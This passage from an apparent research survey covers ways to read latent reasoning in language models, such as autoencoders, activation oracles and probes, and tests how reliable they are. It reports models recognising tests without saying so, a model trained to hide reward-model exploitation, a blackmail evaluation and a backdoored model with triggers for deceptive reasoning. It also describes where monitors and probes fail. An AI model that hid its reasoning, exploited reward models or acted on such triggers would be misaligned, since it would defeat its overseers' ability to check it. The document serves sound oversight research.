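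Secret words are also easier to find than most intermediate results. A model hiding the word "moon" may represent it throughout a conversation, while the result of 24 − 9 might appear in only one of six latent thoughts.

### Rebuilding the vector from its description

Most of an oracle's training questions need known answers, which restricts them to properties that researchers can label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the vector. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two models. A verbalizer reads a vector $h$ and writes a description $z$, and a reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

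$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)} \big[ \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \big]$$

The verbalizer (AV) and the reconstructor (AR) both start as copies of the subject model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the vector.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received such a vector as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many text snippets and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write Claude's summaries from the matching vectors, and the reconstructor to turn those summaries back into the vectors.

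The verbalizer then writes descriptions of new vectors, and reinforcement learning makes those that allow a closer reconstruction more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial style helps keep the text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average vector:

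$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Guessing the average vector every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training on Claude's summaries typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The method takes a lot of computing power. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

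### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case that resembles Maya's problem. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that unwritten result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

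The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. They mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for faulty training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies.

Researchers tested whether Opus 4.6 recognizes tests without writing that it does. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model check the translator's descriptions of the vectors at those tokens for signs that Opus suspected a test. They counted a transcript if at least one description showed such a sign. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted, and in seven of those 10, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but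 the rate generally fell when researchers made the tests more realistic and rose when they altered the model's vectors to strengthen its suspicion.

The same experiment shows how a verbalizer can miss a step. In one evaluation, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The verbalizer's descriptions of tokens right next to that statement didn't include the idea of a test. If a description leaves out an idea, the supervisor can't conclude that the idea is absent.

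Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an automated audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and hide this. An auditing agent that could talk to the model and read the descriptions was able to identify this motive without the training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks vectors into a fixed set of features, did not reliably help. But the descriptions mentioned reward models only when the vectors came from just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from a verbalizer trained on vectors from two-thirds of the way up revealed some of the individual behaviours but not the motive behind them.

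Methods that read hidden vectors have done less well in other audits. Denamganaï cites AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, on which prompting methods beat tools that read the models' internals, including activation oracles.

### False details in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizers make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names, quotations or other details. Claims repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to repeated claims.

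This advice would be hard to follow when grading latent steps. "Subtracting pencils in a word problem" describes the theme of Maya's second step equally well whether the model got 13 or 15. The result is a detail, and it might not be repeated. In the crossword problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded from Coconut, for example, the number 40 topped the list at only one of seven positions.

In theory, the reconstructor could help detect false claims, because a claim that doesn't match the vector shouldn't help rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were noisy. The researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

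### How a false description can give a good reconstruction

Denamganaï tested how well the reconstructor can tell a true description from a slightly false one, using a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Each candidate description $c$ got a score for how closely its reconstruction pointed in the same direction as the real vector:

$$\text{score}(c; h) = \cos\big(\text{AR}(c),\, h\big)$$

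The verbalizer's own description counted as the true one. The alternatives were either descriptions of other conversations or copies of the verbalizer's description in which another language model had changed one claim, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright".

| Alternative description | How often the original scored higher |
|---|---|
| From a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
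| Same description with one claim changed | 60.2% (standard error 6.7) |
| Guessing | 50% |

It was easy to tell from a description which conversation a vector came from, but reconstructions from the original descriptions were barely closer to the real vectors than reconstructions from copies with one false claim. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, while the original reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the real vector. The move was also almost at right angles to that error, so the false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

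Replacing 15 with 13 in a description of Maya's second step would be the same size of change as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Rewarding only the reconstruction does very little to train the verbalizer to get that number right.

The 60.2% needs some caution because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. If it is false, the reconstructor is choosing between two false claims, with no reason to prefer either. A reconstructor that recognized every true claim and guessed whenever both were false would still score only 60% if about a fifth of the original claims were true. The test also covers only one autoencoder and claims that someone could check against the conversation. It doesn't cover claims about what the model was computing or planning, which might be easier or harder to verify. I find the tiny effect on the angle more convincing than the percentage because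 it doesn't depend on whether the original claim was true.

Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found the same gap between identifying a vector and describing it. According to Denamganaï, the right vector could be identified from Chalnev's descriptions among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet much simpler linear probes classified the same vectors better. Chalnev took the 95.7% mainly as evidence that the two models could pass information to each other, not that the descriptions were good.

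Part of the reason is that the two models learn together. If the verbalizer wrote "a story about fishing" every time the subject model was subtracting, the reconstructor could learn to turn "fishing" back into a subtraction vector, and the reconstruction would be good even though the description was false.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï also describes, shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from mostly implausible descriptions. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from normal summaries and the other from deliberately implausible ones. After reinforcement learning, the autoencoders explained 70% and 68% of the variance, but a language model judged only 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the second one's. The first one's figure had been 21% before reinforcement learning, so its descriptions became less plausible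 as its reconstruction improved. The result may not carry over to larger models, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such rise in false claims with Claude. Of their three autoencoders, the one for Opus 4.6 explained the least variance but did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were. This comparison is hard to interpret because the subject models differ.

Both groups looked for hidden codes in the wording and found little sign of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, which reduced accuracy only slightly. In Denamganaï's version of the test, a typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's reconstruction. But a paraphrase of "a story about fishing" is still about fishing, so these tests can't rule out false statements that carry information through their meaning.

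Many of the true statements may be summaries of the text. Denamganaï cites work by Anurin, who found that one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer with a moderate loss of accuracy. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction quality came from summarizing the prompt. A supervisor of latent reasoning already has the question, so they learn nothing new from a summary of it.

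### Blind spots for what is always present

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on vectors from the exact model it will inspect can make it perform worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained activation oracles on vectors from these copies. The oracles all trained on the same questions and differed only in which model supplied the vectors.

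The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the hidden word when the subject model gave hints freely and was fine-tuned only on the word game.

| Source of the oracle's training vectors | Exact word named | Word or a close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

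An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became bad at reporting "leaf" in particular. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", that oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. These differences were smaller for subject models that refused to discuss their secret, because every oracle was worse at reading those models.

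The vectors still contained the word, since the oracle trained on the original model could usually name it. A probe could also identify the word from the specialized oracle's own hidden states, so the information reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored some of the lost probability.

The oracle probably learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in all the training vectors and never helped to answer a question. This is a problem for supervisors because a flaw that affects all of a model's latent thoughts is among the most important to report, and training on those thoughts could teach the oracle to leave it out. Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment suggests training the oracle on the original model instead, but this is harder for Coconut because the GPT-2 model it came from doesn't produce latent thoughts.

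### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

A supervisor could tolerate many wrong readings from an oracle if there were a signal showing which ones to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares several ways to get such a signal. The experiments used four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

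The simplest method was to ask the oracle how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Another was to sample 20 answers and use the share that agreed with the most common one. In the third, called forced choice, the researcher supplied a list of all 20 possible words and measured the probability the oracle gave each. The AUC columns show how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones.

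| Subject model | Correct, free answer (%) | Correct, forced choice (%) | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 64.6 | 0.516 | 0.829 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4 | 53.3 | 0.404 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7 | 59.0 | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3 | 55.0 | 0.531 | 0.887 | 0.959 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether an answer was right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement between samples worked much better. It was also reasonably calibrated. At the standard sampling temperature, the agreement score differed from the actual chance of being right by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points.

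Forced choice, in which an oracle picks a word from a list, was best at separating right from wrong answers and more than doubled the accuracy of two oracles. When an oracle's free answer was wrong, it was usually a generic word such as "secret" or "password". Given the list, the oracle picked the right word in a third to a half of those cases, so it may detect a word that it fails to write in a free answer. Among the most confident half of the forced-choice answers, at least 90% were right.

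These AUCs are pooled across secret words, and some words were about ten times easier to recover than others, so part of the score may reflect which problems are easy, as with the reward models for Huginn and Coconut. Accuracy also depends on which layer the vectors come from. In a separate test on Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6% with vectors from halfway up the network and 41% with vectors from three-quarters of the way up.

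Forced choice could suit simple arithmetic, where a supervisor can list every whole number up to 100 and see whether 13 or 15 gets the higher probability. It would be less useful for finding a fault in a plan, because the supervisor would have to think of the fault before the oracle could confirm it.

### Tests with a known intermediate concept

Models learn secret words through fine-tuning rather than producing them while reasoning. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark that is closer to reading a reasoning step, with 2,400 fill-in-the-blank problems that each require an unstated idea. In one problem, the blank is the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", which the model should reach by way of "black hole".

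They didn't test activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. Their own method, Concept Lens, starts with a more elaborate form of vocabulary projection that accounts for how a vector affects later layers. This projection might suggest the token "black". The subject model then uses the original problem to complete the phrase, giving candidates such as "black hole". To score a candidate, the method has the model read it in a fixed sentence, extracts a vector for it, and compares that vector with the one under inspection.

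Across five text models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the right concept appeared among the top ten at some middle layer for an average of 36.6% of problems with one projection and 54.5% with another. An earlier method with a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and projection. Like the forced-choice results, this suggests that confirming a given concept is much easier than finding it.

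The candidates depend heavily on the problem text. Given the problem and the right first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, so a plausible candidate may come from the question. The score does depend on the vector, which offers some protection against this. But finding the right concept in a list of ten doesn't show that a reader would notice a wrong one. In the problem about Bailey's savings, the correct result was also in Coconut's top ten, but the model answered with a different number.

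One example from Gong and colleagues is more encouraging. A model answered that Noor is the youngest both for a consistent puzzle and for one that contradicted itself. On the second puzzle, Concept Lens produced the phrase "contradiction between the statements", though the model's answer didn't mention a contradiction. A supervisor who saw that phrase would know to check the reasoning, even if they couldn't tell which step was wrong.

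### Moving from text models to latent thoughts

Applying either kind of verbalizer to Coconut would require some changes. Both start as copies of the subject model, which works when that model can already hold a conversation. A copy of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on equations probably couldn't explain much. A larger model could write the explanations instead, and Denamganaï mentions a design in which several models share one decoder, with a small adapter for each.

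The warm start for a natural language autoencoder is another obstacle. It uses Claude's summaries of the text up to the point where each vector was taken, but Coconut produces no text between its first latent thought and its last, so all six thoughts would get the same summary of the question. Reinforcement learning could then teach the verbalizer to describe the thoughts differently, since its descriptions have to distinguish the vectors, but those descriptions wouldn't have to be true.

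The compute needed to describe vectors would also limit how many steps a supervisor could read. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each vector. Describing Coconut's six thoughts would therefore take about 3,000 tokens, which may be acceptable, but describing Huginn's 32 passes would take about 16,000 tokens for every token Huginn writes.

### LatentGRM, a judge that reasons in vectors

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a verbalizer on latent reasoning. Its system, LatentGRM, reads a request, two responses and a list of criteria, and decides which response is better. Judges of this kind normally write an assessment of each criterion before they decide. LatentGRM instead produces a shorter sequence of vectors. Each is a weighted average of word vectors, much like the latent steps in Latent Thought Credit.

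Training starts from written assessments, which Yuan and colleagues divide into chunks averaging about eight tokens. They try to end each chunk at the end of a sentence or clause, so one chunk might contain the judgment that a criterion is met and the next might contain the reason. One vector then replaces each chunk. This gives LatentGRM clearer step boundaries than CODI or Huginn, but, as with Coconut's thoughts, a vector does not necessarily contain the text it replaced.

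With a majority vote over five attempts, the eight-billion-parameter version of the judge averaged 69.0% accuracy on eight sets of comparisons, compared with 68.1% for a judge that trained on the same data and wrote out its assessments. It was also six to seven times faster on the four sets where Yuan and colleagues measured speed.

A separate interpreter turns the vectors back into a written assessment. It learns to predict the teacher's text $c$ from the input $x$ and the full latent trajectory $z_{1:N}$:

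$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \text{CE}\big(c_{1:M} \mid x, z_{1:N}\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy averaged over the $M$ tokens of the assessment. The interpreter runs only after the judge has finished, so it can't affect the decision. Yuan and colleagues report that the interpreter can recover verdicts on individual criteria and the reasons for them.

That result comes from trajectories made by compressing a teacher's written assessments. In use, LatentGRM generates its own vectors, which have no written version to compare them with. The interpreter could also produce a sensible assessment without relying much on the vectors, because $x$ includes the request, the criteria and both responses. To measure what the vectors contribute, a researcher would need to replace them with vectors from a different problem, or remove them, and see how much the text changes.

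Yuan and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the judge's decision. For 398 pairs of responses, they changed one criterion to favour a particular response and generated a new latent trajectory. They put this trajectory into the judge but left the original criteria in the prompt. The judge's preference moved towards the favoured response, so the vectors carry information about the criteria. The test doesn't show whether the interpreter describes that information correctly. If a developer used LatentGRM to grade another model, people would have to rely on the interpreter to learn the grader's reasons too.

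## Can probes detect misaligned reasoning in latent steps?

A supervisor with one specific worry about a model can use a simpler reader than a verbalizer. A linear probe multiplies each number in a latent thought by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Here $z$ is the latent thought, $w$ contains one weight for each of its dimensions, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the probe has 769 numbers to learn from labelled examples.

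A verbalizer can describe things nobody asked about, but its descriptions can be false. A probe produces no text, so it can't add false details, but it tests only for the one property it was trained to detect.

Probes have a good record on models that reason in text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites linear probes that separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. The best probe for each agent flagged more of the sabotage than monitors that read text, both at a 1% false alarm rate. Google has deployed probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

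### A model trained to reason in two ways

Training a probe to detect misaligned latent reasoning requires examples of it, and nobody can find those by reading the vectors. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) avoided this problem by training a model whose reasoning depends on special tokens at the start of the prompt.

The training data came from 12,000 short stories about social situations. In one, Jeff doesn't feel like going to his son's baseball game. The moral action is to go anyway, and the immoral one is to invent a work meeting. For each story, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five steps of immoral reasoning. The immoral steps involved considering deception and playing down harm to others. One token, the arming trigger, was paired with immoral reasoning. Another, the release trigger, allowed an immoral action only if the arming trigger was also present.

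| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Share of training data | Moral actions when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 40% | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | Moral | 20% | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | Moral | 20% | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 20% | 12.4% |

Ramjee trained GPT-2 with Coconut's staged curriculum, using two latent thoughts per written step. The tests used six latent thoughts, the number that separated the conditions most clearly. GPT-4o judged the actions, and its judgments had matched human labels on 92.5% of 200 examples.

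With only the arming trigger, the model nearly always chooses the moral action, so a supervisor who reads its answers would notice nothing wrong. Adding the release trigger usually makes it choose an immoral one. Ramjee calls a latent trajectory "armed" if adding the release trigger would cause this switch, so labeling a trajectory doesn't require interpreting its vectors.

### Which thoughts carry the signal?

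Ramjee trained a separate probe for each of the six positions, using 10,000 stories. The positive examples had both triggers, and the negative examples had only the release trigger. Ramjee then tested the probes on 1,000 new stories, comparing those with only the arming trigger to those with no trigger. Because nearly all the actions in this test were moral, a probe couldn't pass it by predicting an immoral action.

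| Latent thought | Accuracy on the training comparison (%) | Accuracy on the new comparison (%) | AUC on the new comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 89.4 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 84.7 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 78.3 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 64.8 | 0.724 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 58.3 | 0.651 |

At the first thought, the probe caught 88.7% of armed trajectories and wrongly flagged 9.4% of clean ones. By the sixth, it caught 56.3% and wrongly flagged 8.3%. These rates, from an appendix, imply 74.0% accuracy at the sixth thought, while the accuracy in the main results is 58.3%. Ramjee doesn't explain the difference. The signal fades in both sets of figures, but by different amounts.

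The vectors themselves follow the same pattern. Calculated from average cosine similarity, the angle between armed and clean thoughts shrinks from about 5.6 degrees at the first position to 2.4 degrees at the sixth, while the angle between armed thoughts and those produced with both triggers grows from about 2.9 degrees to 5.8. Ramjee interprets this as "plan then suppress", in which the model starts to plan something immoral and then corrects course before it answers.

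### Is the probe detecting the trigger?

The release trigger appears in both the positive and the negative training examples, so the probe can't have learned to detect it. But in both the training and test data, the arming trigger appears in every positive example and no negative one. A probe that detected a leftover trace of that token would do just as well, and searching the prompt for the token would score 100%.

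The model's latent thoughts are almost identical with the release trigger alone and with no trigger, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. This is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that a token in the prompt doesn't have to leave much of a trace. However, the release trigger alone never changed what the model had to write in training. The arming trigger changed the reasoning steps and, combined with the release trigger, also changed the action, so keeping track of it was useful in training.

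By the last stage of training, all five steps were latent, and most examples tested only the action. A model could do well on those by storing the fact that the arming trigger was present, without reasoning about deception. I think Ramjee's results show that a probe can detect a state that makes an immoral action available, but not that the state contains immoral reasoning.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a probe can fail badly when two properties always occur together in its training data. Truth probes trained only on contexts where the model complied had an AUC near zero, meaning that they put almost every pair in the wrong order, so they had learned some other property. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 on the same test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-evaluated eight earlier probes and also found that the mix of training data affects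 how well a probe separates the intended concept from others that accompany it.

Ramjee's data would allow a better test. With both triggers present, the model still chose the moral action in 12.4% of stories. Since all of these stories have the same triggers, a probe that gave lower scores to the trajectories that ended morally would have to be detecting something other than the triggers. Some of the 12.4% will be GPT-4o's mistakes, which would make the result less clear. Another option is to train a model with an extra trigger that changes only the style of its reasoning, and check whether the probe responds to that too.

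A classifier that reads only the prompt would be another useful control. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used one to test probes for harmful requests on 15 text models. Probes that read the vector at the end of the request did about as well as classifiers trained on the text of the same prompts. Probes that read the vector just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false alarm rate. This advantage came from tracking each model's decision to refuse, so such probes are least useful when the model is fully willing to help with something harmful.

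### A test in which every prompt has the cue

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, avoided the problem with the trigger by adding a hint to every question, such as "I think the answer is 1020". To check whether the model had relied on the hint, they ran it again without the hint. They counted a case as reliance if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was there. Since every prompt the probe was tested on had a hint, detecting the hint could not help it identify reliance.

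Ferreira and colleagues used CODI and SIM-CoT, a variant that also trains a decoder to recover one written step from each latent thought. Both were built on Llama-3.2-1B. The original maths models did worse with a correct hint than without one, so the researchers trained them further to use hints. This training therefore induced the models' reliance on hints, as in Ramjee's experiment.

The table shows the AUC of probes that read the hidden states at the answer, both on their training dataset and on a different one. The training-dataset figures are derived from the changes that Ferreira and colleagues report.

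| Model | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | Everyday questions, same dataset | Everyday questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning steps | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Written steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

On maths, the probes worked almost as well for latent reasoning as for written reasoning, and most of the signal carried over to a new dataset. On everyday questions, the probe for SIM-CoT performed close to chance once the dataset changed. It had still done better than one would expect from SIM-CoT's own decoder, which kept producing lines like "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" whatever the question was.

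These results are limited evidence about latent steps. The probe worked just as well on a model with no reasoning steps, which means that much of the signal doesn't depend on them. The hint was also always correct, so when a model follows nearly every hint, whether it "relied" on one depends mostly on whether it could have solved the problem alone. A probe could therefore score well by detecting hard questions. Some of the signal remained when Ferreira and colleagues trained probes on the latent thoughts only, and on maths those probes beat a text classifier applied to the thoughts' vocabulary projections.

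### When bad answers are rare

Ramjee's test had equal numbers of armed and clean trajectories, and about 90% of the probe's flags at the first thought were right. In normal use, almost all trajectories should be clean, so a much smaller share of flags would be right at the same error rates.

Suppose a probe checks each of six latent thoughts and has a 1% false alarm rate at each one. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a clean answer is

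$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 0.059$$

or 5.9%. Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad and the probe catches 90% of those. Out of 100,000 answers, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags about 5,850 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 1.5% of the flags are right.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because thoughts in the same trajectory resemble one another, so false alarms will tend to occur together. If they always did, only 1% of clean answers would get a flag, and 8.3% of flags would be right. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports the same problem with a probe for AI agents that leak. A threshold that flagged about 5% of individual actions in normal runs raised at least one alarm in a sizeable share of the runs where the agent refused to leak. When the threshold was set so that about 5% of whole normal runs had an alarm, the probe caught only about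 a third of leaking runs before the first leak.

Catching 90% at a 1% false alarm rate is also optimistic, even for a probe with a high AUC. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the bad trajectories when it flagged 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% when it flagged 2%. A monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) had an AUC of 0.957 and caught 64% of bad cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

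How often a detector's flags are wrong also depends on what the harmless cases look like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) estimated that if 2% of cases were attacks, 11.7% of one detector's flags would be right if the other cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. *Position* (2026) found that deception probes raised many false alarms on honest text that looked deceptive, such as when a model translated someone else's lie. A probe might likewise flag a latent model that is working out how a fraud was committed as if it were planning one.

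### Combining scores and checking flags

One remedy is to require at least two flags before treating an answer as bad. If false alarms were independent, only 0.15% of clean answers would get that many flags out of six. If the probe still caught 90% of bad answers, 38% of the answers that met the threshold would be bad. But the second flag would add no information if false alarms always occurred together, and the rule would miss bad answers that show a signal at only one position. In Ramjee's model the signal fades, so a rule that relied on the later thoughts would miss more armed trajectories.

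Averaging can also make a probe less accurate. When Ramjee trained a probe on the average of all six thoughts, its accuracy on the new comparison was 68.7%, compared with 89.4% for the first thought alone. The problem can be far worse in long texts. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the cyberattack requests that Kramár and colleagues hid in very long prompts. Using the highest running average instead cut the misses to under 2%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%.

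*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) treats a probe's scores as a time series, which could preserve patterns such as a high score that later falls, but waiting for a pattern takes time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that require a run of consecutive flags, using a lower threshold to keep the false alarm rate the same. These alarms flagged more of the text before a failure, but the first alarm came no earlier.

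A slower second check can remove many false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the formula for two checks whose mistakes are independent:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\Omega \Lambda_1 \Lambda_2}{1 + \Omega \Lambda_1 \Lambda_2}$$

$\Omega$ is the number of bad answers for each clean one, here 1/999. $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ are each check's catch rate divided by its false alarm rate. For the six-thought probe, $\Lambda_1$ is 0.9/0.059, or about 15. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, so $\Lambda_2$ is 18. The table compares the options for 100,000 answers and also includes Ramjee's probe at the first thought.

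| Rule | Bad answers flagged, of 100 | Clean answers flagged, of 99,900 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of six thoughts flagged | 90 | 5,846 | 1.5% |
| At least two thoughts flagged | 90 (assumed) | 146 | 38% |
| Any thought flagged, then a slower check | 81 | 292 | 22% |
| Ramjee's probe, first thought only | 89 | 9,391 | 0.9% |

The second check runs on only about 6% of answers, so it can use more compute on each one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) instead sent a fixed share of cases to a monitor that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. They got a lower error rate by using Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases than by using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

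A second check adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe and a separate text classifier make more independent errors than two text classifiers do. But a text classifier has little evidence to use when the misaligned reasoning is latent and the answer looks fine. The slower check would have to be either an experiment on the model or a verbalizer, which reads the same vectors as the probe and could miss the same things. When the prompt contains a hint, a supervisor could rerun the question without it, as Ferreira and colleagues did to make their labels. The equivalent for Ramjee's model is to add the release trigger, which only someone who already knew about the backdoor could do.

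### What a score at each step means

A probe can score a latent thought as soon as the model produces it, with almost no extra computation, so a supervisor could stop the model after the first thought, before it writes anything. Du and colleagues' correctness classifier for Huginn, by contrast, needs the finished answer.

Ramjee gave all six thoughts in a trajectory the same label, depending on the triggers in its prompt, so the probe at each position estimates whether the trajectory is armed, not whether that particular thought is misaligned. A low score at the sixth thought might mean that the model has dropped its plan, or only that the sixth thought contains little information about whether the trajectory is armed. To find the step where the reasoning goes wrong, a probe would need to be trained on trajectories that contain both good and bad thoughts, each labelled separately. Ramjee's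 written training data contain something like this, since the steps have different roles, such as considering deception or dismissing harm, but those roles may not carry over to the latent thoughts.

The choice of label also limits what a probe can detect. If a supervisor ran a probe for deceptive reasoning on Maya's pencil problem, a low score would be correct but would not reveal the error in 24 − 9 = 13. To catch it, someone would have to think of subtraction errors, collect latent thoughts with and without them, and train another probe.

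Even within deception, one probe may not be enough. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions used to create the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A single general-purpose probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organizations decide which threats they care about and train a probe for each. This is sensible for known threats, but every added probe brings its own false alarms, and none covers kinds of error nobody has thought of. A probe trained on a broad label such as "wrong answer", like the classifier for Huginn, could detect some unforeseen errors but wouldn't show what kind they were.

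## Does the model use what the reader reads?

Suppose a probe correctly finds 13 in one of the latent thoughts about Maya's pencils, where the right value is 15. The error matters only if the model uses the 13 to produce its answer. If the rest of the model depended on a thought $z$ only through a matrix product $Wz$, a probe could find the 13 along a direction $u$ with $Wu = 0$, even though changing the thought along $u$ would not change the answer.

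A supervisor who graded that number would be grading something the model didn't use to reach its answer. If the number was wrong, the supervisor might give a low grade even though the model took the right result from the question and correctly answered 25. Or the probe might find a correct 15 while the model based its answer on a wrong number stored elsewhere, and the supervisor would pass the faulty step. A reader's accuracy doesn't rule out these errors, since it may come partly from recognizing easy questions.

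### Changing a thought and checking the answer

The standard test is an intervention. Researchers run the model once and record its answer $y_i$. They then run it again, overwrite the thought at position $t$, let the model recompute everything that follows, and record the new answer $\tilde y_i^{(t)}$. Over $N$ problems, the flip rate is the share of answers that change:

$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\tilde y_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\big]$$

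The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the average thought, random noise or a thought from another problem. Some researchers overwrite all the thoughts at once, or remove them so that the model answers straight after the question.

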